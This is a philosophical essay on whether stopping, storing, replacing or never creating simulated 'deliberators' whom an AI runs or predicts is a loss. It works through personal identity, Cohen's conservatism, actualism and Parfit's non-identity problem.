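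If a civilization's program involves no chance, anyone who keeps only the program and its starting state can recover year 40 by running the first 40 years again, so deleting the later state isn't quite final. But the deliberators would have to live those years a second time. If a second run contains new experience, as Bostrom has argued, each of them gains another 24 units during it, and anyone who had a wretched childhood goes through it again.

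Restoring an old backup raises a different problem. Suppose the operator deletes the year-40 state and restarts everyone from year 10. Each deliberator lives 40 years in the first run and 90 in the second, worth 24 + 54 = 78 units, which is 18 more than an uninterrupted life would have given her. But the extra units don't answer the complaint of the deliberator at year 40, who loses everything she has learned since year 10, any friends she has made in that time, and perhaps the argument that changed her mind.

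Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a similar case, in which a company builds an emulation called Emma from thousands of brain scans. The company tests her values by deceiving her, and when she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tries again. Bradley and Saad tell the story of one individual because they think it's easier to see the wrongs done to Emma than to a population of digital minds treated as a statistic. If it would be wrong to erase Emma's last 30 years, it doesn't become acceptable when the operator does it to all 10 billion deliberators at once.

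It is harder to say what is lost when there are copies. If the operator stops one of two identical runs, the other continues with the same memories and plans. Each person in the stopped run loses 36 units of future experience, but everything the deliberators were trying to do continues in the other run. If the runs diverged 30 years ago, however, each person has become two people with separate friends and projects, and keeping one doesn't preserve the other. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, such as those over intellectual property or a reputation. It would be a stretch to conclude that they share a single right not to be killed, which the operator could respect by leaving one of them running.

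The deliberators may also have a claim that other stored people lack. Bostrom and Shulman think society may owe something to AIs that turn out to be well aligned, because everyone else gains so much from them. They think it could preserve early systems now and compensate them later. The deliberators worked out what the whole future should contain. If the operator stores them and their successors have wonderful lives because of that work, it seems ungenerous not to give the deliberators their last 60 years when there is room.

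### When the successors are the deliberators continued

The successors might be the deliberators themselves, not different people as we have assumed so far. Suppose the operator moves each deliberator to better hardware at year 40 and removes her tendency to panic, and she then gains 0.8 units a year instead of 0.6. She ends up with 24 + 48 = 72 units, 12 more than she would have had. If she is still the same person, nobody has replaced her, and the change is closer to medical treatment than to killing.

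The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, meaning overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. In his best-known example, a machine scans your body, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. Parfit thought this was about as good as ordinary survival, whether or not the replica is strictly you. Bostrom and Shulman take a similar view of moving a mind from one computer to another. They say this can give people what they want from survival and needn't be objectionable if those people consent.

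Not everyone accepts this. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three views of what we are: human animals, creatures with the capacity for self-awareness, or minds. If you are an animal, a file on Mars or anywhere else can't be you. But the deliberators aren't animals, at least while they are running on a computer, so that view is little help in deciding whether one of them survives a change of machine.

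Being similar to someone is not enough to be a continuation of them. If the deliberators write a specification for happier people who share their values, and the AI builds those people from scratch, the successors are not continuations of the deliberators, just as children are not continuations of the parents who taught them to be kind. The successors have no memories of the deliberators' lives, and no deliberator can expect to have the successors' experiences.

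Gradual change is a harder case. If a deliberator keeps 99% of what she had the year before, as assumed earlier, then after 1,000 years she has about one part in 23,000 of what she started with. She doesn't become someone else in any particular year, and the chain Parfit describes never breaks, but the unity McMahan describes has nearly gone. At the start, she has hardly more self-interested reason to care about the person at the end of those 1,000 years than about a stranger. So deliberators who plan to turn themselves slowly into the successors avoid anything that looks like a killing, but they may not get much of what they wanted from a long life.

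### Replacing good lives with better ones

Suppose the successors are other people, there is room for only 10 billion, and they also live for 100 years, at 0.8 units a year. Over the next 60 years, each place in the world yields 36 units if the operator lets the deliberators finish, or 48 if she replaces them now. If someone fills every place afterwards either way, replacing them adds 12 units per place, or 120 billion in total. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would approve. Nebel (2021) points out in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that their view implies we can be morally required to end someone's worthwhile life to make way for a new one.

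Singer has defended a limited version of this idea, which philosophers call replaceability. If a farmer painlessly kills an animal with no sense of itself as existing over time, and another animal that wouldn't otherwise have existed lives equally well in its place, the new life may make up for the lost one. Singer doesn't treat self-aware persons as replaceable, because they have preferences about their own futures that a new person's satisfaction doesn't fulfil. The deliberators are as self-aware as anyone could be, so they aren't replaceable on his view. Arbital considers conscious parts of an AI that never suffer but die as others replace them, and describes this as something many of us would still prefer to avoid.

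Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can make artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should arrange our own extinction and leave the resources to them. Shiller starts from the widely accepted principle that we shouldn't make life worse for future generations in exchange for a much smaller benefit to ourselves, even if our choice changes who those generations are. For example, causing severe global warming for our own profit would be wrong even if the people who suffered from it would not have existed otherwise. He then argues that it's hard to distinguish making the future worse from declining to make it much better, so we should also improve it greatly when this requires comparatively little sacrifice. He concludes that if artificial children would have better lives than human ones,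 we should have artificial children.

The phrase "comparatively little" is important. Shiller says explicitly that nobody should force the change on living people and that it doesn't call for suicide. Humanity would be replaced over generations or slowly dwindle, and the last humans would have each other and their artificial descendants for company. Shiller leaves open whether we would be obligated to do this or it would simply be the decent thing to do.

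This supports letting the deliberators live to 100 and then filling their places with successors instead of their own children, but it doesn't support stopping them at year 40. Stopping them now gains 120 billion units in total but takes 360 billion from people who already exist, so their sacrifice is not small. But if the deliberators have only ever been a prediction, no existing deliberator has to give up anything, and Shiller's reasoning applies in full.

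Shiller answers three objections, and some of his answers work better than others for the deliberators. One objection is that our imperfections make our lives deeper. He replies that we could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, and that it would be very lucky if evolution had given us exactly the right ones. This seems correct, and the ten-billion case already accounts for it, since the successors' 80 is supposed to count everything that makes a life go well.

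Another objection is that we could improve people instead of replacing them. Shiller thinks it would be easier to start from scratch, because nobody designed human bodies to be easy to fix, and they need a lot of food and space. His argument is much less convincing for people who are already software. An operator who can run 10 billion minds can probably edit them too, and if editing can bring a deliberator to 72 units, her death is harder to justify.

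The last objection is that humanity adds to the variety of the world. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that we could keep a token number of humans anyway. If each place takes 20 units over a full life, keeping 10 million deliberators would take only 200 million of the 800 billion units. But this would save only the kind. The other 9.99 billion deliberators would still die, and the survival of some of their neighbours would be an odd reason for them not to mind.

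### Cohen's bias towards what already exists

If existing people are more than places where welfare occurs, there should be some reason to keep them even when replacing them would raise total welfare. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a general bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen thought that we should value a good thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it. He was on the political left and wasn't defending conservative politics.

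Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's David. If Michelangelo could make an even more beautiful statue of Eve, but only by destroying David and reusing its unique material, then on Cohen's view he should leave David alone. Pugh and colleagues note that similar reasoning could apply to extending the lives of existing people instead of replacing them with a new generation. The bias isn't absolute, so a big enough improvement can justify the loss, but we should still regret it.

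Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book, puts the bias into symbols. If *x* is the value of the existing thing and *y* the value of its replacement, we should replace it only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*),

where Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that the existing thing gets. For each deliberator over the next 60 years, *y* is 48 and *x* is 36. The operator should replace her if the extra weight is less than 12 units and keep her if it is more. Bader asks how anyone is supposed to determine the size of the bias, and it is a fair question, because here it decides whether 10 billion people live or die.

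Cohen's bias applies differently to deliberators who have lived and deliberators who have only been predicted. As Bader explains, "existing" here means existing whatever we choose. At year 40 the deliberators exist whatever the operator chooses, because nobody can undo the 40 years they have lived. The successors exist only if she creates them, so the bias favours the deliberators. An AI that has only predicted the civilization can still create the deliberators, the successors or neither. Both groups depend on its choice, so the bias favours neither. If somebody were certain to run the civilization next year whatever anyone decided, the bias would already cover the deliberators, although they don't exist yet.

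Bader points out a serious flaw in this way of protecting them. Once the operator has replaced the deliberators, the successors exist too and get the same extra weight, so she now has reason to keep an outcome she previously had reason to avoid. If the deliberators are in storage and there is still room for only 10 billion, waking them would mean stopping the successors, and the bias now counts against doing so. An operator who wanted to replace the deliberators could therefore get around the protection by acting quickly.

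Some of the examples may also show less than Cohen thought. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo finishes Eve and immediately has a better idea for the same material. Destroying an hour-old statue seems much less bad than destroying David, which suggests that our reluctance to destroy David is largely due to its long shared history. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that ordinary theories of value fit our judgments about Cohen's cases just as well, although it adds a case that does favour him. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) bases the reason to preserve things on people's attachment to them and the pain of severing it. That explains why a family keeps its old dog, but it gives little reason to preserve a civilization that would end all at once, because nobody would be left to feel the pain.

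Nebel's version suits people better than statues. A person is worth caring about for her own sake, so we have reason to want her life to go well, and it usually goes better for her if it continues. That is a reason to keep her even when someone equally valuable could take her place. But Nebel, like many other philosophers, accepts that coming into existence can't be better for a person than never existing. Caring about people for their own sakes therefore gives us no reason to create more of them.

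On this view, the operator at year 40 has 10 billion reasons not to press the button, one for each deliberator, and none of them depends on whether the successors' lives would be worth more. Bader similarly suggests that existing things may have a status we should respect, rather than extra value. Neither suggestion applies to a deliberator whom the AI only predicted, because she has no life that could go better by continuing.

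## If they never existed: whether anyone can be worse off

The simplest argument that there is no loss if an AI only predicts the deliberators has two premises: every loss is a loss for someone, and if nobody ever instantiates the deliberators, their absence isn't a loss for anyone. It follows that their absence isn't a loss.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who still thinks something was lost has to give up a premise. The core of the person-affecting view is that every loss is someone's loss, which is easy to accept when both outcomes contain the same people. If a hospital builds a new wing and no one is better off for it, it's hard to see what the wing has improved, at least in terms of welfare.

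The matching principle about improvements, that an outcome must be better for somebody to count as better at all, is harder to accept when the outcomes contain different people. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, imagine two futures with the same number of people. In one, everybody has an excellent life. In the other, a different set of people have hellish lives. People alive today do equally well in both. The excellent future is clearly better. But if living can't be better or worse for a person than never existing, the excellent future isn't better for the people in it, and the hellish one isn't worse for the people in that. The principle then implies that the excellent future isn't better.

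Most philosophers who see this problem give up the person-affecting premise. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz keep a version of it and argue that living can be better or worse for a person than never existing.

### Comparing a life with no life

The philosopher Jan Narveson thought this comparison was nonsense. If someone says that a child is happier as a result of being born, Narveson asked in 1967, "with whom, or with what, are we comparing his new state of bliss?" The child wasn't less happy before he was born. John Broome later turned the doubt into an argument, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote in full. Applied to a deliberator, it has four steps:

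1. Suppose it is better for her to live than never to have lived.
2. Then, if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her.
3. But if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for.
4. So it couldn't have been worse for her, and the supposition in step 1 is false.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. "Better for" relates three things: a state in which the deliberator lives, a state in which she doesn't, and the deliberator herself. They assume that a relation can hold only if everything it relates exists. The two states are abstract, so both exist as possibilities whichever one comes about. If she is alive, all three things exist, so living can be better for her than never having lived. Never having lived *is* then worse for her, but it doesn't follow that it *would have been* worse for her if she had never lived, because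 she wouldn't have existed and the relation couldn't have held.

People sometimes compare their own existence with never having existed. A woman can be glad that her parents met, although she wouldn't have been around to be sorry if they hadn't. Spencer similarly argues in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* that a miserable person can prefer a world in which he never exists, even though he would have no preferences in that world.

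If a deliberator has a welfare of 60 when somebody creates her, you might still ask what she has when nobody does. Melinda Roberts has answered that she has zero, because someone who doesn't exist has no properties and therefore no welfare. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this nonsensical, since only someone who exists can have a level of welfare, including zero. In the ten-billion case, zero is the welfare of a neutral life, which somebody has to live, so a deliberator who never exists has no figure to compare with 60.

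They therefore need a way to compare living with never existing, and they suggest asking what the person's guardian angel would prefer for her sake. An angel who cared only about this deliberator would rather she lived at 60 than never lived, and would rather she never lived than lived at −60. They admit that this is circular if "for her sake" just means "because it is better for her", but they think even a circular account can show how the ideas are related.

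Bykvist argues in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence* that creating people doesn't make them better off than they would otherwise have been, because nothing has any value, even neutral value, for someone who doesn't exist. He thinks we can still benefit people by creating them, but only in the sense that we create things that are good for them. Parfit also held that causing someone to exist can be good for her without being better for her.

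Arrhenius and Rabinowicz seem to have a stronger argument than Broome, but this matters surprisingly little for the deliberators. On Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's account, living is better for a deliberator only if she exists. Creating the deliberators would have greatly benefited each of them, but if the AI never creates them, there is nobody for whom their absence is worse.

To say that someone *is* worse off, you have to accept that more things exist than most people think. If David Lewis is right that other possible worlds are as real as ours, the deliberators are living in one of them and can stand in relations to our world. Timothy Williamson holds that everything exists necessarily, so a person who never lives still exists as something merely possible, though he leaves open whether anything can be good or bad for her. Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, also argues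 that not coming into existence can, in an important sense, harm a person. But most people don't think the children they never had exist anywhere, and it would be risky to rest the deliberators' case on the claim that such people do exist.

Another way to resist the simple argument is to ask what would be true in either outcome, not only in the one that comes about. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz argue for this by pointing out that if we avoid creating people whose lives would have been hellish, our choice isn't better for anyone who exists, but it is still the better choice. They therefore prefer a wider principle, which they credit to Holtug: if one outcome is better than another, it would be better for someone who would exist if one or the other came about. The deliberators would exist if "both" came about, and it would then be better for them, so the principle allows us to say that "both" is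 better than "successors only" even if nobody ever instantiates a deliberator.

To conclude that "both" is the better outcome, we need a further principle. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz propose that one outcome is better than another if it would be better for everyone who would exist in either. Suppose that the successors enjoy the deliberators' company, so that "both" gives each successor 81 instead of 80. Then "both" is better for the successors whichever outcome comes about, and better for the deliberators if they exist, so it is the better outcome. With the original figures, the successors have 80 either way and the principle doesn't apply, but it would be strange if the answer depended on one unit per successor.

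Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that the principle behind this support, together with their view about existence and a few modest assumptions, also implies that for any population with very high welfare there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. Some people will take that as a reason to side with Broome after all.

### Four views about whose interests count

Anyone who holds a person-affecting view has to specify whose interests count. They could count only people who exist now, people who exist now or will exist later, people who will exist whatever we choose, or everyone who exists in any outcome we could choose. Philosophers often use the name "actualism" for the view that counts everyone who ever actually exists. W. V. Quine held this view, saying that we should respect the interests of future people, but only of those who will actually exist.

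The table applies these views to an operator whose AI has only predicted the deliberators. It assumes that a good life is better for the person who lives it than never existing, and that the people already alive do equally well in every outcome.

| Whose interests count | Is "successors only" worse than an alternative, with room for 10 billion? | With room for 20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| People who exist now | No | No |
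| People who exist now or will exist later | No, if she chooses it | No, if she chooses it |
| People who exist whatever she chooses | No | No |
| Everyone who exists in any available outcome | No, if welfare adds up | Yes, worse than "both" |

Only someone who counts the interests of everyone in any available outcome would object to "successors only", and only when there is room for more people. In that case, "both" is as good for the successors and better for the deliberators, so we don't need to add up their interests to compare the two outcomes. When there is room for only 10 billion people, the deliberators' interests still count, but their 600 billion units are outweighed by the successors' 800 billion.

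If someone had already run the civilization, all four views would count the deliberators, because they would exist now and would have existed whatever she chose next. People who hold any of the first three views should therefore care a great deal about whether the AI's prediction created anyone.

Counting only people who exist now also makes the successors' welfare irrelevant, so the operator has no reason of this kind to give them 80 instead of 8. *What is Moral Actualism?* (Bax, 2023) defends the view despite this drawback, comparing future people to a future soulmate, to whom nobody thinks you must be faithful before you meet. On this account, people today may still conserve resources for later generations, because they can hold themselves to general moral standards that give no particular person a claim. This makes the view easier to accept, but similar reasoning could support creating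 the deliberators. If we can have a general standard of doing well by people who don't exist yet, we could also have one in favour of creating good lives, even though no deliberator could claim anything under it.

If we count only people who will exist whatever we choose, the answer can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the successors are certain to exist and the operator can give each of them either 80 or 40. They count, so she should give them 80. Now suppose she could also create nobody, though she has no intention of doing so. The successors' existence now depends on her choice, so they no longer count, and on this view there is no longer any objection to giving them 40.

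### When an act is right only if you do it

Actualism avoids both problems. It counts the successors if they are going to exist, and idle options don't affect it. Its difficulty is that its answer depends on what she chooses, as the words "if she chooses it" in the table indicate.

Suppose there is room for 20 billion. If the operator chooses "successors only", only the successors count, and she has done nothing wrong. If she chooses "both", the deliberators exist and count, and "successors only" would have been wrong because it would have deprived them of their lives. Even "deliberators only" is right if she chooses it, since no successors would exist to be worse off and the deliberators have 60 either way. Whether an option is right therefore depends on whether she takes it, which philosophers call normative variance. Advice beforehand can't help her choose among the three, because whichever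 she takes will have been right.

Broome thinks this is enough to cast severe doubt on actualism. Spencer finds some of it quite natural. If we create Joy, who has a happy life, we are glad we did, and not creating her seems as if it would have been a mistake. If we don't create her, neither choice seems mistaken. This fairly describes how many parents and many childless people feel. But the operator still has to choose, which is harder than judging a choice afterwards.

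In *Voices from another world*, Hare (2007) argues against actualism with a case in which judging the choice afterwards doesn't help either. As Bax retells it, Kate must create either Jack or Jane. Each would be relentlessly miserable and would prefer never to exist, and Kate doesn't mind which she creates. If she creates Jack, he counts and Jane doesn't. Creating Jane would have been better for Jack, so Kate should have created Jane. If she creates Jane, then by the same reasoning she should have created Jack.

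So Kate knows in advance that she will do the wrong thing and that the right thing will be whatever she doesn't do. Hare, whom Spencer quotes, calls someone in this position "weakly fated". Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, calls the situation a variance dilemma, to distinguish it from an ordinary moral dilemma, in which all the options are wrong.

Hare considers a weaker form of actualism, on which Kate assesses each option by the interests of the people who would exist if she took it. On this view, creating Jack is wrong for Jack's sake and creating Jane is wrong for Jane's, whichever Kate does, even though she has to do one or the other. That breaks the basic rule that if you have only two options and ought not to take one, you ought to take the other.

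An actualist can't tell Kate that the two options are equally bad and so she may pick either, though most people surely would. If she creates Jack and defends herself by pointing out that Jane would have been just as miserable, she is appealing to the interests of someone who never exists.

Bax replies that neither Jack nor Jane exists when Kate chooses, so neither counts and she is free to choose either. This removes the contradiction, but it would also leave her free to choose either even if Jane were going to be twice as miserable as Jack.

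Spencer's repair is more promising. He adds a stability condition, so an option must be best both given what Kate actually does and if she takes it. This rules out options that are best only as long as nobody takes them. In the ten-billion case, "successors only" is stable if the operator chooses it, so she may choose it. But in Kate's case neither option is stable, so the view gives no verdict without a further rule. Spencer thinks there is a strong case that Kate faces a real dilemma.

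Hare responds by rejecting actualism. Hare sums up the paper by saying that sometimes what matters is what would have happened to the person in your position, even if that person never exists. Parents who hope that "our first child" will be healthy often mean whichever child they have first, and they can be pleased to have waited a year even though waiting meant that a different child was born.

This makes sense of comparing "deliberators only" with "successors only". In each case somebody fills the 10 billion places, and whoever fills them has 60 in one outcome and 80 in the other. It helps less when there is room for "both", because "successors only" then leaves 10 billion places empty. The successors fill their own places in both outcomes, but under "successors only" nobody fills the deliberators' places.

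### Gustafsson's two-step choices

Gustafsson argues that ignoring merely possible people makes things worse for actual people, whom actualism is supposed to serve. This objection is separate from normative variance, which an actualist might accept as odd but harmless.

In his examples, you first choose whether to go up or down. If you go down, you choose between up and down again, but if you go up, you have no further choice. At the first step you can't control what you will do at the second, but you can predict it. The figures are levels of welfare, and a dash means that the person never exists.

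| What you do | Case One: Alice | Case One: Bob | Case Two: Alice | Case Two: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up at once | 3 | – | 2 | – |
| Down, then up | 2 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Down, then down | 4 | 1 | 3 | – |

Suppose that in Case One you want the greatest total welfare for actual people. If you reached the second step, Bob would exist whatever you did next, so both people would count. You would go up, because Alice's 2 plus Bob's 5 is more than Alice's 4 plus Bob's 1. You foresee this at the first step, so you are choosing between giving Alice 3 by going up now and giving her 2 by going down. You go up, and Bob never exists. Alice is then the only person who counts, and she has 3, but she would have had 4 if you had gone down twice.

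The theory has required you to make choices that are worse for everyone it counts than other choices you could have made. Gustafsson thinks this can't be right. His argument assumes only that, among the people who count, it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, and that making all of them better off is an improvement, so it doesn't depend on utilitarianism.

An actualist could answer that Alice's 4 came with a second person, Bob, who would then have counted too. That answer doesn't work in Case Two. If you reached the second step, you would go up, for a total of 8 rather than 3. Foreseeing that, you go up at the first step, because it gives Alice 2 instead of 1. You end up with Alice alone at 2, when you could have had her alone at 3. The result is the same if you care about average welfare instead of the total.

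The actualist might then blame you for not sticking to a plan. On this view, you should work out the best sequence of choices open to you and follow it, without worrying about whether you will abandon it later. This solves Case Two but not Case One. In Case One, the best plan at the first step is to go down twice for Alice's sake, but once you have gone down, Bob counts as well and the best plan is to go up. If you do as you ought at each step, Alice gets 2, although you could have given her 3 by going up at once.

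Gustafsson has a third case, for people who follow plans. Alice could live alone at 1 if you went up immediately. The plan that looks best for her would give her 2, but it would also create Bob at −8. Once you start on that plan, Bob counts, and your duty becomes to avoid creating him. By following the theory at each step, you leave Alice alone at −1.

The actualist might ignore Bob at the second step too, because he never in fact exists. Then you would plan to go down twice in Case One, and Alice would get 4. Gustafsson asks how anyone standing at the second step, with Bob's existence already guaranteed, could know that this wasn't the actual world. He also changes the figures so that going down twice gives Alice 2 instead of 4. Both choices at the second step then give Alice 2, and someone who ignored Bob would have no reason to give him 5 instead of 1.

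An operator could face something like Case One. Let Alice stand for the successors and Bob for the deliberators. The operator considers running the deliberators too because they would be useful to the successors. Once they existed, she would have to give them a fair share of resources, leaving the successors with less. She decides against running them because they would matter morally if they existed. The same figures are also a problem for the view that we should count only people who exist whatever we choose, since Bob doesn't qualify at the first step but does at the second.

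Gustafsson concludes that silencing merely possible people "comes with a cost to actual people". Roberts (2018), in *Modal Ethics*, argues from a different case that merely possible people have moral status. One person could live alone with a welfare of 10, have 11 while a second person exists at 1, or exist with her at 5 each. If he lives alone, an actualist should say that this was wrong, because he could have had 11. But perhaps the option with 11 wasn't acceptable, because it leaves the second person at 1 when she could have had 5. If so, her interests help explain why it was all right for him to live alone, although she never exists. Spencer replies that this case depends partly on how much equality matters.

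These arguments make it hard to say that the deliberators' interests are irrelevant just because nobody ever creates them, but they don't show that the deliberators have a claim to be created. In Roberts's case, the second person's interests count against treating her badly if she exists, and Jack and Jane would both rather not exist. You could accept everything Hare, Gustafsson and Roberts say about merely possible people and still think that it isn't a misfortune for anyone when a good life is never started.

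### Whether consulting the deliberators gives them a claim

The deliberators differ from other merely possible people in that somebody has asked what they think, or at least worked out what they would have said. If this difference were enough to create an obligation, we could owe something to the deliberators without owing it to every child that anyone might have had.

One reason to think that the civilization's members have a moral claim, even if they never exist, is that we know who they are. Claims on behalf of possible people often seem hopeless because there are endlessly many such people, and nobody can say which ones a couple failed to have. In Christiano's construction, by contrast, a mathematical definition picks out every member of the civilization. The operator also treats their judgment as the best available guide to what matters, and it's awkward to do that while treating their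 lives as if they didn't matter. And if society might owe something to well-aligned AIs, as Bostrom and Shulman suggested, the successors might seem to owe something to the deliberators who gave them the world.

But if the AI only predicted what the deliberators would conclude, the AI did the reasoning, using evidence about real human beings. If anyone deserves thanks, it is probably those human beings and the people who built the AI. Similarly, a chess player who wins by asking herself what a perfect player would do doesn't owe the perfect player a share of the prize, because that player was only an idea she relied on.

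A special claim would also be far too easy to create. Bax describes Kalani, who takes a job in New York and puts off having the baby she would have tried for in Liverpool. Suppose that before deciding she spends a month imagining that child as a grown woman, and the imagined woman tells her to go. It's hard to believe that this gives the child a better claim to exist than a child Kalani's neighbour never thought about. If it did, Kalani could have avoided the obligation by being less thoughtful. Similarly, an AI that carefully considered many ways the deliberation might go would owe lives to everyone in all of them, but would owe nothing if it had guessed carelessly instead.

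The case against a special claim is stronger. If good lives that nobody creates matter, they matter because of what they would have contained, so a deliberator at 60 has no stronger claim than anyone else at 60 who was never consulted. Knowing who the deliberators are might still matter if the operator had already decided to fill 10 billion places with good lives. She would have a detailed forecast of how the deliberators would get on and could reasonably choose them for that reason, as an employer might hire the candidate whose references she has already checked.

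## When the chosen outcome holds different people: the non-identity problem

Suppose there is room for only 10 billion people, and the operator hasn't run anyone yet. She can create the successors at 80 without making any deliberator worse off. But she could defend creating the deliberators at 60, or even 10 billion other people at 1, in the same way.

Most people think it would be bad for someone to create people with a welfare level of 1 when she could have created different people with a level of 80. But if an act can be bad only by being worse for someone, it's hard to explain why. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, because the people in one outcome aren't identical to the people in the other.

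### How an act can be worse for no one

The standard example comes from "The Non-Identity Problem", a chapter of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A 14-year-old girl decides to have a baby. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start that affects his whole life, though his life is still worth living. If she waited, a different egg and sperm would produce a different child, and this boy would never exist. So her decision isn't worse for him, even though it's natural to tell her that waiting would be better for her child.

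In 1982, Gregory Kavka called this the paradox of future individuals. It follows from three assumptions: nobody could have grown from different genetic material, small events affect which children people conceive, and our duty is to avoid making people worse off.

The problem also affects whole societies. Parfit imagines a community that uses up its resources, so that people live slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. The policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, so after a century or two, everyone alive owes their existence to it. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. When choices change who exists, the person-affecting intuition seems to imply that we can "do no wrong", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* puts it.

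You could object that the girl's son had a right to a good start in life. Parfit recalls a man who wrote an angry letter to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was 14 when she had him, and their early years were hard, but he thought his life was well worth living. Parfit points out that such a man could waive his right. It would still have been better if his mother had waited, because she could have given some other child a better start. A deliberator at 60, whose life goes well throughout, would have even less to complain about.

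Parfit's provisional answer was a principle he called Q, which says that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one in which people are worse off is worse, even if they are different people. Q implies that "deliberators only" is worse than "successors only", so creating the deliberators would bring a net loss and declining to create them would not. Q doesn't apply when there is room for 20 billion people, because "both" contains twice as many people as "successors only". Parfit wanted a wider theory that would explain Q and cover such cases, and he called it Theory X because he hadn't found it.

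### The two medical programmes

Even someone who accepts Q might think that a bad outcome is worse if the same people could have been better off. Parfit tests this with two conditions that cause the same disability in children, which isn't severe enough to make it doubtful that their lives are worth living. If a pregnant woman has condition J, a simple treatment protects the child she is carrying. Condition K has no treatment, but it always disappears within two months, so a woman who has it can avoid having a disabled child by waiting to conceive.

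A government has money for only one of two testing programmes. Pregnancy testing would find and treat condition J, sparing 1,000 children a year a disability. Preconception testing would find women with condition K, and doctors would advise them to wait before conceiving. Each year, 1,000 children without the disability would then be born instead of 1,000 different children with it. If the government cancels pregnancy testing, some people will live with a disability that doctors could have cured, but if it cancels preconception testing, the people born with the disability would never have existed had the programme gone ahead.

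Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile. Whichever one the government cancels, the same number of people will have the disability. He stipulates that the people doctors could have cured don't know this, so the missed chance doesn't make their lives harder. If doctors did cure them, they would be luckier than the other group, but they have no stronger claim to be cured. Parfit calls this the No-Difference View, on which it makes no moral difference whether a worse outcome is worse for particular people.

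We can set up the ten-billion case the same way. Suppose the operator is about to start two servers, North and South, each with room for 10 billion people, and can improve only one. On North, the improvement raises the people who will live there anyway from 60 to 80. On South, it replaces the planned people with different ones.

| What she pays for | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Improving North | 10 billion people at 80, who would otherwise have had 60 | 10 billion people at 60 |
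| Improving South | 10 billion people at 60, who could have had 80 | 10 billion people at 80, in place of different people at 60 |

Either way, 10 billion people live at 80 and 10 billion at 60. On the No-Difference View, the 20 units per person count the same on both servers, so she has no reason to prefer improving one over the other. But if she improves South, everyone on North misses out on 20 units they could have had, whereas nobody misses out in that way if she improves North.

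In his draft *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017), Parfit said he had once assumed that most people would accept the No-Difference View, but that this was "not yet true". Many prefer what he calls a Two-Tier View, on which we have reason to avoid bad effects that are worse for nobody, but less reason than if they were worse for someone.

In *The Dual Reason-Giving Force of Welfare*, Harney (2025) defends a related position that counts both how well off people are and how much they gain or lose. Suppose that in one outcome Ali has 100 and Bel has 50, and in the other Ali has 50 and Cam has 100. The figures are the same, but Ali does much worse in the second outcome, and Harney thinks this gives us a reason to choose the first. As a crude illustration, suppose that a gain to someone who will exist anyway counts for 50% more. Improving North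 is then worth the equivalent of 300 billion units, and improving South 200 billion. Combining the two kinds of reason is difficult, though. Harney finds that if we add up each kind across everyone and then combine the sums, a large enough gain or loss can give us reason to create an unhappy person rather than a different, happy one.

Parfit has another objection to giving such gains extra weight. The figures here are years of life, and a dash means the person never exists.

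| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | – |
| B | 80 | – | 60 |
| C | – | 60 | 80 |

Tom lives 20 years longer in B than in A. Dick's life in A is also 20 years longer than Harry's in B, but they are different people, so on the Two-Tier View Tom's gain counts for more and B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B because Harry gains, and A is better than C because Dick gains. Each step from A to B to C and back to A would therefore be an improvement.

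Harney avoids this by comparing each outcome with all the others that are available. When all three are available, each contains the same gains and losses, so none has the advantage. Parfit considered a similar reply from the philosopher Larry Temkin and thought it might work for what we ought to do, but not for which outcome is better, since an outcome's goodness can't depend on what else somebody could have brought about. That seems right, so you can agree with Parfit that the operator's two improvements lead to equally good outcomes and still think she should improve North.

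Parfit allows for something like this. In one of his cases, Jack is 70 and about to die, and we can either give him one more year or ensure that the next person to exist will live to 80 instead of 60. Parfit finds it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack, even though the outcome would be worse. An operator who has already run the deliberators could give the same reason for letting them finish their lives, while still accepting that the successors' lives would be better.

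### Accepting that nobody acts wrongly

In David Boonin's version of the problem, Wilma can take a pill once a day for two months before conceiving and have a sighted child, Rocks. She doesn't bother, and has Pebbles, who is blind. In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, Boonin (2019) argues that she has done nothing wrong. He knows this seems implausible, but thinks every way of avoiding this conclusion is less satisfactory.

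Parfit explains that Boonin agrees things go much worse if Wilma has Pebbles, but compares her choice with failing to give a small sum that would save a distant child's life, which many people think is regrettable but not wrong. On this view, an operator who created the deliberators instead of the successors would cause a net loss without doing anything wrong. If she declines to create the deliberators, there is no personal loss, whether or not there is room for more than 10 billion, and no net loss if there isn't. Boonin's view is about wrongness, so it doesn't settle whether leaving 10 billion places empty makes the world worse.

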